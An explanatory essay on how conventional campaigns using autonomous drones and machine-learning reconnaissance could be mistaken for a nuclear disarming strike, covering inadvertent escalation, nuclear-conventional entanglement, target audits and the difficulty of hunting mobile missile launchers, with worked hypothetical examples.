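# How Conventional Autonomous Weapons and AI Reconnaissance Could Be Mistaken for a Nuclear Disarming Strike

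## How a conventional attack can be taken for a disarming strike

The nine states with nuclear weapons also have conventional forces they could use against one another. A war between two of them might turn nuclear even if neither wanted it to. This could happen if one state attacked the other's radars and missile units with conventional explosives, for ordinary military reasons, and the other's leaders concluded that the attacker was trying to destroy their nuclear arsenal. Drones that pick their own targets, and software that searches satellite and drone data for military vehicles, could make this mistake more likely. How likely depends largely on the operation, and judging that requires a few terms from nuclear strategy.

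### Why a state that doubts its second strike may act early

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. When two opponents each know the other has this capability, neither can expect to gain by attacking first. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that this threat of mutual destruction eventually led the United States and the Soviet Union to rely less on pre-emption in their nuclear war plans.

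Counterforce attacks put that arrangement at risk. They target an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them, rather than cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate effectively. It need not destroy every weapon, because an attacker with good missile defences might hope to cope with a handful of surviving missiles. A state can therefore fear a disarming strike even if it expects to keep some of its weapons.

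Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a nuclear balance is stable only if neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate by striking first. Stability depends on beliefs as much as on weapons, so a crisis is unstable if leaders think they would gain by striking first, even if they are wrong.

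A government that expects to lose most of its missiles within a week can no longer protect its ability to retaliate by waiting. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), a state whose nuclear forces look vulnerable may act pre-emptively in a crisis and, in the extreme case, launch first. There is also strong pressure not to launch, since a state that fires first at a nuclear-armed opponent invites the destruction it was trying to avoid. An early launch could look sensible only to leaders who think that a nuclear attack, or a defeat they regard as equally bad, is coming anyway. They would lose their deterrent by waiting if they were right, but launching on a mistaken belief would start a nuclear war.

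Launch on warning is one answer to this problem. Under this policy, a state fires its nuclear weapons once sensors report an attack, before the attack lands, instead of retaliating with whatever survives. This prevents missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it leaves only minutes to check the warning. It also makes the decision to launch depend on the early-warning system, the satellites and radars that detect an incoming attack and report it to leaders. Some, but not all, nuclear-armed states plan for launch on warning.

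### The weapons and the sensors

The weapons at issue carry ordinary explosives but differ from older bombs and missiles in how they find their targets. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the Pentagon's, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduced when the current directive took effect. The Pentagon also includes weapons that a human operator supervises and can override, as long as they need no further input to attack.

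The term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning outside the Pentagon, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out, and a White House memorandum of 2026 ordered a review of the Pentagon's own directive on such weapons. The Israeli Harpy drone, which detects and attacks radar emitters, has arguably met the Pentagon's definition since the early 1990s, and an attacker needs to hunt radars at the start of an air campaign. More recently, the Russian V2U can choose and strike targets with no operator involved, according to Ukrainian intelligence. Other drones could carry out a whole attack alone, but the rules of the force that flies them require a human to approve it. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends as much on policy as on engineering. Officers of an attacked state cannot tell from a drone's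 wreckage what rules its operators were following.

AI reconnaissance is the use of machine learning to find, identify and track targets in data from satellites, drones and other sensors. It probably contributes more to the misreading than the weapons do. A mobile launcher, the vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile, has little armour and survives by moving and hiding. According to Horowitz and colleagues, counterforce attacks are ineffective largely because launchers and submarines are hard to find and then hard to track for long enough to hit. Machine learning could in principle make both tasks easier. But Horowitz and colleagues caution that a disarming strike needs real-time information, which limits how much any improvement in searching can help.

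They judge overall that conventional autonomy may improve counterforce operations but is more likely to "be seen to" improve them. SIPRI's view of the near term is compatible. It expects large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure, but thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. The fear of losing an arsenal can therefore be much greater than the danger, though the gap will differ between states, and that fear is enough to cause trouble.

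### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Strategists distinguish two ways a war can escalate without anyone choosing to escalate. Escalation is accidental when a malfunction, error or loss of control causes an escalatory act that nobody intended. It is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately without knowing that the act crosses its opponent's red line.

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes one escalation that began with an accident and another that began with a deliberate act whose consequences were misjudged. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. In late 1950 United Nations forces deliberately drove deep into North Korea. American officials had considered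 and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but it did, and the war went on for two more years. China had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realise that they had failed to understand. For decades historians placed China's red line at the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, but research in Chinese records now suggests that it was much further south, at the 38th parallel. If historians could misplace the line after years of study, a wartime planning staff could too.

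Mistaking a conventional campaign for a disarming strike mostly resembles the Korean case. The attacker deliberately strikes radars and hits the intended targets, but misjudges how the other side will interpret the strikes. A malfunction can still start the process. A drone might classify a nuclear launcher as a conventional one and destroy it, and the attacked state's leaders would then respond deliberately to an accident. Morgan and colleagues stress that real crises often mix these mechanisms. Horowitz and colleagues are less worried about accidents, which they say have raised tensions many times without leading to escalation. The London raid is evidence against such a general claim, although it happened in a war that was already well under way.

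The distinction matters because better engineering reduces accidents but does not prevent inadvertent escalation. A weapon that works flawlessly may alarm the other side more than one that misses. Threats don't help much either, because a government cannot be frightened out of a step that it does not know is escalatory. It needs to learn where the red line is, but Morgan and colleagues point out that the state best able to explain the danger has good reason to keep quiet, since the explanation would reveal its own weaknesses. Soviet leaders, for example, could hardly have warned in print, as an American political scientist could, that a conventional war might leave Soviet nuclear forces exposed.

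### Posen's argument

The idea that a conventional campaign can produce nuclear pressure as a by-product comes chiefly from the political scientist Barry Posen. He published a first version in the article *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), which warned that the pressures of a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make". He gave the full account in his book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991).

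Posen based the argument on the military competition between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Europe during the 1980s. In a conventional war, NATO would have tried to suppress Soviet air-defence radars, and its navies might have attacked Soviet ballistic missile submarines in the Arctic. As their warning system failed and they lost their most survivable missiles, Soviet leaders might have feared that an American nuclear first strike was next, which would have given them a reason to use nuclear weapons while they still could. Posen treats this kind of escalation as a "natural accompaniment" of conventional fighting on land, at sea or in the air, which can occur without a mindless accident or a government that prefers nuclear war. Air operations are central to the case, and Posen devotes a chapter to them and an appendix to a model of how air forces suppress enemy air defences.

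That war never happened, so the argument rests on analysis of forces and likely operations rather than an observed outcome. It has lasted because it did not depend on anything specific to the Cold War. Posen extended it to every pair of states with both conventional and nuclear weapons, and saw no good reason to hope that small and medium nuclear powers would easily reach a stable balance.

In Posen's account, Soviet leaders feared that conventional attacks would clear the way for a nuclear strike. Accurate drones and AI reconnaissance now make another fear at least imaginable, that conventional weapons alone could disarm a country by destroying its launchers one by one. A government could hold either fear or both, and they imply quite different estimates of how much of its nuclear force would survive.

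### The chain in five links

Posen's argument, adapted to these weapons, comes down to a sequence:

1. A conventional campaign hits or watches things that nuclear forces depend on.
2. The attacked state's leaders conclude that the attacker can find their arsenal.
3. They read the campaign as a disarming strike, under way or in preparation.
4. They fear losing their weapons before they can use them.
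5. They disperse the weapons, raise the alert, delegate launch authority or launch.

A conventional campaign can look like a disarming strike even if it never comes near a nuclear warhead. Many states practise entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or of the systems that support them, so an attack on one threatens the other. A reconnaissance drone circling over the forests where launchers hide can also cause alarm without destroying anything, because it suggests to the officers below that the launchers could be attacked next. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 showed how readily a conventional war can create this danger. ThePrint (2025) quoted Matt Korda, a SIPRI researcher, as saying that strikes on nuclear-related military sites, together with disinformation from third parties, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". The two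 countries stopped fighting without using nuclear weapons, so the case illustrates only how escalation could begin.

Leaders could believe that an attacker is able to find their arsenal but doubt that it means to destroy it. Their judgment would then depend heavily on how they interpret the attacker's choices, and the type of weapon may matter more than the attacker expects. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because they suited the job. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. Leaders facing the first mass use of autonomous drones might well see it the same way.

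Leaders' fear of losing their nuclear forces depends on what they think would survive. A government that is certain its submarines would survive can wait even when its launchers are under attack.

The possible responses vary greatly in seriousness. Raising the alert takes hours to days, and the Soviet Union, the United States and China have each done it in past crises without launching nuclear weapons. Delegating launch authority guards against the loss of the capital or its communications, but it gives the decision to more people, who know less. Even the milder steps can make matters worse. Launchers that leave their garrisons travel on roads where the attacker's software is already searching for vehicles, and the attacker may mistake their departure for preparation to fire. Dispersal can therefore start the cycle of misreading again on both sides.

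The chain also gives a rough way to estimate probabilities. The chance of reaching the end is the chance of the first link, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. For illustration, raising the probability of each of five links from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the chance of reaching the end from about 3 per cent to about 33 per cent. One piece of news, such as the destruction of a single nuclear launcher, could raise all the later probabilities together, so an analyst who estimates each link as if the others had not happened will underestimate the overall chance.

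### State A and State B

In a hypothetical war, State A uses AI reconnaissance to find State B's air defences and conventional missile units, and attacks them with autonomous drones carrying ordinary explosives. A's leaders want to protect their own aircraft and bases and do not plan to attack B's nuclear forces, but B cannot confirm this. B has 100 nuclear missiles: 40 in silos, 48 on mobile launchers and 12 on one submarine at sea.

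Each part of this arsenal survives in its own way. The silos do not move, so A can be presumed to know where they are, and their protection is concrete and steel. The mobile launchers rely on concealment. The submarine relies on the size of the ocean, and because there is only one, its 12 missiles survive together or not at all. If B's leaders expect a fraction *s* of the silo missiles to survive, a fraction *m* of the mobile ones, and give the submarine a probability *u*, then the number they expect to keep is

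40*s* + 48*m* + 12*u*.

Suppose they believe, rightly or wrongly, that A can destroy three quarters of the mobile missiles, and suppose they trust the submarine. The number of missiles they expect to survive can still vary, even if A's drones behave identically. If they expect A to keep using only drones, and judge that drones cannot break open a silo, they expect 64 missiles to survive: 40 in silos, 12 mobile and 12 on the submarine. If they expect nuclear warheads to follow and destroy every silo, they expect 24 to survive, or 12 if they also lose confidence in the submarine.

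Anyone assessing A's plan must therefore estimate how likely B's leaders are to mistake this campaign for a disarming strike, and how far they would go if they did, from dispersing their launchers to firing their missiles, while the war is still conventional.

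## Identifying targets that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

The chain starts when a conventional campaign hits or watches something that nuclear forces depend on. Anyone assessing such a campaign should therefore begin with the attacker's target list and mark every entry that has a nuclear function. A target has one if losing it would make it harder for the other side to hide, protect, command or fire its nuclear weapons. Most of the marked entries will be radars, command posts, bases and vehicles that the attacker wants to hit for conventional reasons, and a planner who looks only for nuclear weapons will miss them.

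### Three forms of entanglement

Much of the work on such targets comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and especially from the physicist James Acton. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) divides the problem into weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support, and conventional threats to nuclear weapons and their command and early-warning systems.

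Dual-use weapons are common. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) found that every Chinese, Russian and American aircraft with a nuclear mission also had a conventional one. An observer can rarely tell what such a weapon is carrying, because warheads are small and crews keep them out of sight. Other weapons have separate nuclear and conventional versions that look similar, such as China's DF-21 missile, which has two of each. The nuclear DF-21A rides on an articulated tractor-trailer in a flat-topped canister, while the conventional versions have a one-piece vehicle and a canister with a long nose, so an analyst with good satellite images can tell them apart. The appearance of the newer nuclear version was not publicly known in 2020.

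Acton expected Russia to field longer-range dual-use missiles after the treaty banning American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres collapsed in 2019. Russia has since built the Oreshnik, which it says can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. It fired one without a nuclear warhead at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and in December 2025 it announced that Oreshnik launchers had gone on duty in Belarus.

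Russia keeps missile submarines and strategic bombers at the same bases as conventional warships and aircraft, so an attack on the conventional forces could also destroy part of its nuclear force. The Russian contributors to the Carnegie volume attribute this to cost and administrative convenience, and deny that Moscow meant to shield its conventional forces. China has kept its nuclear and conventional missile brigades apart, but their launchers move. To estimate how far, Acton uses an old arms-control treaty that confined Soviet mobile missiles to deployment areas of 125,000 square kilometres. A circle of that size has a radius of about 200 kilometres, so launchers from brigades based less than 400 kilometres apart could end up on the same roads. Public information in 2020 showed only one pair of Chinese brigades within that distance that might operate nuclear and conventional versions of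 the same missile. But a leaked Chinese military textbook from 2004 allows for moving conventional missiles between theatres in wartime, which would make a peacetime map of garrisons a poor guide to their locations.

Dual use is hardest to see in command and warning systems. American early-warning satellites and radars look for nuclear attacks and also cue defences against conventional missiles. Russia's warning radars also track objects in space, and Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) suggest in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that the United States might attack these radars in a conventional war to protect its satellites. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls such strikes "incidental attacks", meaning attacks that are intended to weaken conventional operations but also damage nuclear command.

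An attacker can create an entangled target by deploying a new weapon. Long-range hypersonic gliders would be largely invisible to existing warning radars, and early-warning satellites would probably be the best means of detecting their launch. If the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russia's early-warning satellites, which may previously have served only a nuclear purpose, would become worth attacking in a conventional war. An analyst's list of entangled targets may therefore become outdated even if nobody has moved or rebuilt any of the targets.

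### Acton's three routes to escalation

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argues that conventional strikes on dual-use command and warning systems could lead to nuclear escalation in three ways. One is crisis instability, in which the attacked state comes to fear for its nuclear forces, as Posen described. For example, if the United States destroyed communications that China uses for its conventional missiles, China might conclude that an attack on its nuclear missiles was imminent. Acton and colleagues add that a hunt for attack submarines may look exactly like a hunt for missile submarines, and that an attacker may hit a nuclear missile by mistake. The threatened state might disperse its launchers, issue nuclear threats or, in the extreme case, use a few nuclear weapons first.

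Another route is what Acton calls misinterpreted warning, in which the attacked state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack is coming, though it may be quite confident that its arsenal will survive. For instance, Russia might attack American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past missile defences in Europe. Acton remarked in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that to Americans "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war".

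The remaining route, the damage-limitation window, applies to a state that plans to limit the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting the rest. The United States has such plans. According to Talmadge (2019), they probably serve to make China worry that Washington would tolerate more risk in a crisis than Beijing would. Finding mobile missiles before they launch requires very capable sensors and communications. If China began to destroy those sensors and communications in a conventional war, American leaders might fear that damage limitation would soon be impossible and act while they still could, perhaps by striking anti-satellite weapons deep inside China.

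Readers took this last argument to mean that the United States could disarm China or Russia, and Acton later added a preface to correct them. Acton thinks damage limitation would almost certainly fail, but leaders in a large war might be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how badly it would work. So this route requires only a plan that leaders take seriously, even if the plan would fail.

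Acton gives evidence that China and Russia would have strong reasons to strike American warning systems in a conventional war, and that even a few hits could impair the United States' view of a nuclear attack. No war has tested what would happen after such strikes. Acton's argument broadens what someone marking a target list would count as having a "nuclear function". A warning radar would count even if the state's missiles would be safe without it. So would the sensors a state uses to search for its *opponent's* missiles, but only if that state plans for damage limitation.

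### The same strikes seen from Washington, Beijing and Moscow

In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2017) considers a conventional war in which American forces attack Chinese missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems. She argues that the campaign would actually endanger some of China's ability to retaliate, and that wartime conditions would make Chinese leaders especially pessimistic about the danger. They could then reasonably fear that the United States was attacking their nuclear forces with conventional weapons or preparing to do so with nuclear ones, and might regard limited nuclear use as their least bad response. Leveringhaus (2017), reviewing the article, praised it as one of the most rigorous accounts of how far such a campaign would extend.

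Majalla's *Beijing's Nuclear Option* illustrates the problem at sea. If China used attack submarines to blockade Taiwan, the US Navy would almost certainly hunt them and would probably threaten China's four missile submarines in the process. Talmadge (2021) described China's sea-based deterrent as rudimentary and vulnerable to American anti-submarine forces.

A rebuttal published by Arcanum puts the odds of this scenario "somewhere between nil and zero". It objects that Talmadge assumes an immediate full-scale assault on the Chinese mainland, whereas a real war would be a maritime campaign. The disagreement is largely about which targets the United States would attack. If it left the mainland alone, it would not strike most of the air defences, launchers and command posts that worry Talmadge, though a maritime war would still involve hunting submarines. The probability of a misreading therefore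 depends on the war plan, and an estimate for "a US–China war" in general is not very useful.

In the 2017 Carnegie volume on how Russian and Chinese specialists see the danger, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov report that Russian leaders have long feared a massive disarming strike with conventional precision weapons. The three doubt that such a strike would work. But Russian strategists expect a major war to open with days or weeks of conventional air and missile attacks, so an American campaign with limited aims would look to them much like the war they have prepared for.

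They also say that Russia might begin the sequence for launching its intercontinental missiles if it lost its early-warning satellites. The launch would probably wait until ground radars confirmed an attack or until someone destroyed the radars. A strike on a warning radar could therefore be much more dangerous an hour after the satellites went silent than on an ordinary day. Marking targets one at a time would miss this danger, because it comes from losing both the satellites and the radars.

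Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese chapter, consider the risk real and growing but somewhat less serious than many foreigners believe. They say most Chinese experts have complete faith in their country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China has found that mixing its nuclear and conventional forces helps protect the conventional ones, and it is reluctant to separate them, though this protection was not why it mixed them. Zhao and Li also give an example of a strike that the two sides might judge differently. Chinese experts believe that an American missile-defence battery in South Korea is really directed at China, and would regard a wartime attack on it as understandable, while American leaders would probably see the attack as an extreme provocation.

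Both chapters report that their countries' strategists have paid little attention to inadvertent escalation. Acton concludes from this that leaders who think escalation is always deliberate will take fewer precautions in peacetime and assume the worst in war. His *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* reports that some Chinese strategists already suspect the United States might destroy China's nuclear forces one by one and dismiss each strike as an "accident". If an attacker hit a launcher by mistake and apologised, that would match what these strategists expect of a deliberate campaign.

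### The DF-26 and errors in both directions

Targets that serve both conventional and nuclear forces can be hard to identify. China's DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that entered service in 2016, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, which Chinese sources sum up as "change the warhead, not the missile". An American planner could mistake a nuclear-armed DF-26 for a conventional one, or the reverse.

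Mistaking a conventional DF-26 for a nuclear one is a false positive. The United States might see launchers leave their garrison for a conventional mission, conclude that China was considering nuclear use, and respond with threats or an alert of its own. After the opposite mistake, a false negative, the United States might destroy a nuclear DF-26 as part of its conventional campaign, and China could interpret the strike as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, since an analyst who calls every doubtful launcher nuclear will miss no nuclear ones but will raise many false alarms.

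Better intelligence would help analysts tell nuclear-armed DF-26s from conventional ones. A DF-26 launcher that met a vehicle known to transport nuclear warheads would probably be nuclear-armed, and an analyst who had followed a launcher from its garrison might know what its crew had loaded. But Acton expects China to hide its launchers under camouflage, in tunnels and under cloud, and perhaps to attack the American sensors watching them. In 2020 it was also unclear whether China would assign the DF-26 to separate nuclear and conventional brigades or train the same brigade for both missions. If a brigade had both missions, knowing that a launcher belonged to it would not show which type of warhead the launcher carried.

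In Cuba in 1962, the United States mistook nuclear weapons for conventional ones and conventional weapons for nuclear ones. Soviet ships had delivered two nearly identical types of cruise missile, one conventional and one nuclear. American analysts correctly identified the conventional type at four sites. The nuclear missiles were still in their crates, and the analysts assumed they were conventional too, so the military planned an invasion without knowing about some eighty nuclear-armed missiles. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, also wrongly assumed, on very little evidence, that Soviet MiG-21 fighters on the island had nuclear weapons.

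McNamara wanted any American air strike to include the fighters *because* they might be nuclear. Marking a target as nuclear may therefore make it a higher priority for attack instead of protecting it, unless the mark comes with an instruction about what to do.

### When the order names a class

In an ordinary air campaign, planners choose specific targets, such as a particular radar or command post. Before the aircraft take off, an intelligence officer can check whether each one also serves nuclear forces. An autonomous weapon may instead have orders to attack any radar that transmits in a certain way, or any vehicle of a certain shape, within a given area and period. Because there is then no list of individual targets to check, the audit has to cover every radar or vehicle of that kind that the weapon might encounter, including those the attacker has never located.

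Such a weapon cannot distinguish the members of the class that have a nuclear role unless someone has encoded the difference, and whether that is possible depends on the target. Engineers could in principle train software to recognise the DF-21A by its trailer and flat-topped canister, although camouflage or a poor camera angle might prevent this. A DF-26 launcher may look the same whether its missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In that case, more training images would not help, and the only clues would be circumstantial, such as the launcher's unit, its escorts or where it has been.

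Radars are even harder to identify. A programmer can exclude a large ballistic-missile warning radar by its coordinates, because it is a conspicuous building at a known location. But two air-defence radars of the same model transmit the same signal, even if one guards an airfield and the other guards missile silos. The second radar's nuclear role comes from its position and from who receives its data, and a drone that homes on radar emissions, such as the Harpy, detects neither.

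A human pilot would not sense them either, and Cuba showed that people can get this wrong even with weeks to study photographs. But the type of order affects when someone can catch the error. If the order names a specific radar, an officer who learns that morning that the radar has been connected to the nuclear command network can cancel the strike. If the order covers a whole class of targets, the officer has to update every weapon before launch or have a way to reach those already in the air.

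An attacker's information about which targets serve nuclear forces becomes outdated as its strikes succeed. Once drones have destroyed several radars, the defender will probably shift their work to the remaining radars, so a radar with no nuclear function on the first day might be covering the missile silos by the fourth. An attacker can exclude targets or whole areas in advance, but the reliability of those exclusions depends on how accurate and current its information is.

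### Is the danger overstated?

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council argue that analysts worry too much about this danger. They contend that the theory behind it rests almost entirely on the idea of "use it or lose it", which they consider a false dilemma. A government that fears for its arsenal can negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, send its submarines to sea or move its launchers into tunnels. They argue that any of these would be better than firing first at a country that can absorb the attack and strike back.

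They add that a bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour arrives six minutes after radar detects it 100 kilometres away, which is too little time to identify it, inform the leadership, decide and launch. They also point out that nuclear-armed states have used dual-capable aircraft in Korea, in the Gulf War of 1991 and in several clashes between India and Pakistan, and nobody has responded with nuclear weapons. They conclude that the United States can keep targeting its adversaries' dual-use systems.

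The objection to "use it or lose it" should keep estimates of a deliberate nuclear launch low, but it is much weaker against the earlier steps. Several of the alternatives that Kroenig and Massa recommend to a frightened government, such as activating mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert and making veiled nuclear threats, are the responses that Acton and Posen fear, because the other side may misread them in turn. Kroenig and Massa also acknowledge that alerts and delegated launch authority might plausibly increase the risk of a nuclear accident. The objection does not address misinterpreted warning or the damage-limitation window, since neither depends on a state's fear of losing its arsenal. The six-minute calculation applies to a single approaching bomber, whereas a campaign against radars and launchers would last days or weeks, long enough for leaders to reach a wrong conclusion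 and act on it.

The historical record offers little evidence for a target audit, which concerns attacks on dual-use systems, because most cases involve the use of dual-capable weapons. India's Mirage aircraft can carry nuclear bombs, but India did not use them to dismantle Pakistan's nuclear command. The only case with a thorough attack on command systems is Iraq in 1991, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Acton makes a similar point about American cruise missiles, which the United States has often fired near Russia but never at it. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that there has been no large war between nuclear powers to test the theory against. Even ten good cases without escalation would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with about a one-in-four risk of escalation in each. Ukraine's strikes on Russian warning radars are a closer test than any case available to Kroenig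 and Massa in 2021.

They also suggest that entanglement may be stabilising, because an attacker who fears escalation will leave dual-use targets alone. That may be true, but the benefit disappears if the attacker takes their advice and keeps striking those targets. On balance, their argument is a reason not to treat every marked target as forbidden, but dual-use targets should still be marked on the list so that a commander who decides to accept the risk knows which strikes carry it.

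### Marking State A's list

State A's planners have named 29 fixed targets in State B: 24 air-defence radars, four command posts of the missile forces, and one long-range radar, targeted because it tracks A's reconnaissance satellites. They have also ordered their drones to attack B's conventional missile launchers as a class. B uses the same type of vehicle to carry its conventional missiles and its mobile nuclear ones, with one missile on each vehicle. The drones will search forests where B has 54 conventional launchers and has dispersed six of its 48 nuclear launchers.

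| Target | Number | With a nuclear function | What B's nuclear forces would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radars | 24 | 6 | Air cover over the silos and the launchers' hiding places |
| Command posts | 4 | 1 | A link that carries orders to nuclear and conventional units |
| Long-range radar | 1 | 1 | Warning of a ballistic missile attack |
| Launchers of one type, attacked as a class | 60 | 6 | Up to six mobile nuclear missiles |

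Eight of the 29 named targets have a nuclear function. None of the 29 is a nuclear weapon, so a planner who looked only for weapons would leave them all unmarked. A's analysts may not find all eight, because the shared command post's role depends on cables and procedures that they cannot photograph.

The class order needs a probability of hitting a nuclear launcher instead of a mark. If the drones destroy ten of the 60 launchers and cannot tell nuclear from conventional ones, on average one of the ten will be nuclear, and the chance that at least one is nuclear is about 68 per cent. If the nuclear vehicles looked different, and the drones' software recognised them and held fire nine times out of ten, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. If B loaded both kinds of missile on identical vehicles, as China can with the DF-26, software that examined only the vehicle could not reduce the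 chance.

Losing one launcher, 1 per cent of B's arsenal, would barely change the number of missiles B could expect to keep. The long-range radar holds no missiles, but losing it would make it much harder for B's leaders to tell whether nuclear warheads were heading for the 40 silos.

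## Estimating how many mobile missiles could be found and destroyed

State B could easily withstand the loss of one mobile launcher. But if State A could find all 48 wherever they were hidden, it could threaten almost half of B's arsenal, and B's leaders would have reason to worry whatever A intended. Specialists disagree about how close any country is to having that ability. Much of their debate concerns nuclear strikes, which can destroy a launcher even if the attacker knows its position only roughly, whereas a drone with conventional explosives has to hit the launcher.

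### The stages of a hunt

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it until a weapon arrives, and hit it. The attacker must then confirm the result, or it will not know how many launchers remain. If it succeeded nine times out of ten at each of the first four stages, it would destroy about two launchers in three on its first attempt. To destroy 95 per cent, it would have to succeed almost 99 per cent of the time at each of those stages. A long campaign allows more attempts, which help a great deal if each has an independent chance of success, but hardly at all if the launcher is in a tunnel the attacker does not know about.

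Detection usually starts with satellites, because aircraft cannot fly over an opponent's territory in peacetime and may not survive there in war. Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that they can see the ground about 30 per cent of the time over land. Using a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, Fetter and Sankaran also found that a camera in orbit could have observed all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours. Launchers can also move between satellite passes. Planet's 21 SkySat satellites photographed a given place about six times a day, so a launcher driving at 40 km/h could cover 160 kilometres between two evenly spaced passes.

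Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a detailed picture, and it works best on stationary objects. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight change their motion causes in the echo's frequency. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more than a truck's does. Radar can also penetrate some kinds of cover. 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) used commercial radar images to find a North Korean experimental missile submarine under a dockside awning that hid it from cameras.

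Analysts can detect something without being able to identify it. According to RFA's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026), imagery specialists examining new buildings near the border with South Korea could not tell for certain whether they were meant for rocket artillery or missile launchers. One specialist, Joseph Bermudez, thought rocket artillery was more likely. Neither weapon had appeared in any image, so the specialists were relying on the buildings and their access roads.

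Tracking is difficult because the area to search grows quickly during any gap. A launcher that leaves a known position at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 40*t* kilometres after *t* hours, an area of π(40*t*)² square kilometres. That is about 140 square kilometres after 10 minutes and 1,260 after 30, so tripling the delay multiplies the area by nine. These are upper limits, since roads bend and a heavy launcher mostly has to stay on them. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) uses an average density of standard roads for China. At that density, the smaller circle contains about 24 kilometres of road and the larger one about 214.

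The type of warhead determines how much this uncertainty matters. According to Li, a 100-kiloton nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher up to 2.9 kilometres away. If an American submarine fired at a launcher's known position, and the launcher drove at 40 km/h during the missile's 14-minute flight, between 8 and 16 such warheads would cover everywhere the launcher could have gone. The United States then had more than 1,600 of these warheads on submarines, and Li assumed that China would have about 20 launchers. Li therefore concluded that the Chinese launchers had to stay hidden, because driving around would not save them if the United States knew where they were when it fired.

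An attacker cannot cover the same roads with conventional weapons. If each weapon destroyed any launcher within 50 metres, covering 24 kilometres of road would take 240 of them, and covering 214 kilometres would take more than 2,000. The attacker therefore needs a weapon that can find the launcher on arrival, or one that is already close by. Cruise missiles would take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. A drone that could survive while circling two minutes away would have to search less than six square kilometres. A's attacks on B's air-defence radars therefore make B's nuclear launchers easier to hunt, even if A attacked the radars only to protect its aircraft.

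The last stage, confirmation, went badly in the best-known hunt for mobile missiles. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against launchers for Iraq's Scud missiles, but nobody could confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile one. Pilots may have hit some without being able to prove it, but an attacker trying to disarm an opponent would have to consider that any launcher not confirmed destroyed might still fire.

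### What machine learning speeds up

Machine learning helps most with the work between collecting data and choosing a target. Software can flag every vehicle of about the right size in thousands of images, compare today's pictures with yesterday's, and match a radar echo to a radio signal from the same place. People could do all this, but not as fast as large satellite constellations now collect data.

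Faster analysis can greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search, but the missile's flight time limits the gain. If analysts take an hour to find a launcher in a batch of images and a missile then takes 20 minutes to arrive, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 8,900 square kilometres. Software that did the analysts' work in one minute would cut this to about 620. Instant analysis would cut it only to about 560, because the missile would still take 20 minutes. Reducing the area much further would require faster missiles or missiles launched from closer to the target.

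Software also cannot recover what the sensors did not record, so more training will not reveal a launcher in a picture that shows only the treetops above it. An opponent can also design vehicles to defeat identification. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile small enough to travel in a vehicle that looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. They think such disguise could be more effective than realistic decoys. For radio signals, decoys may work better, since Fetter and Sankaran expect that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for every real one.

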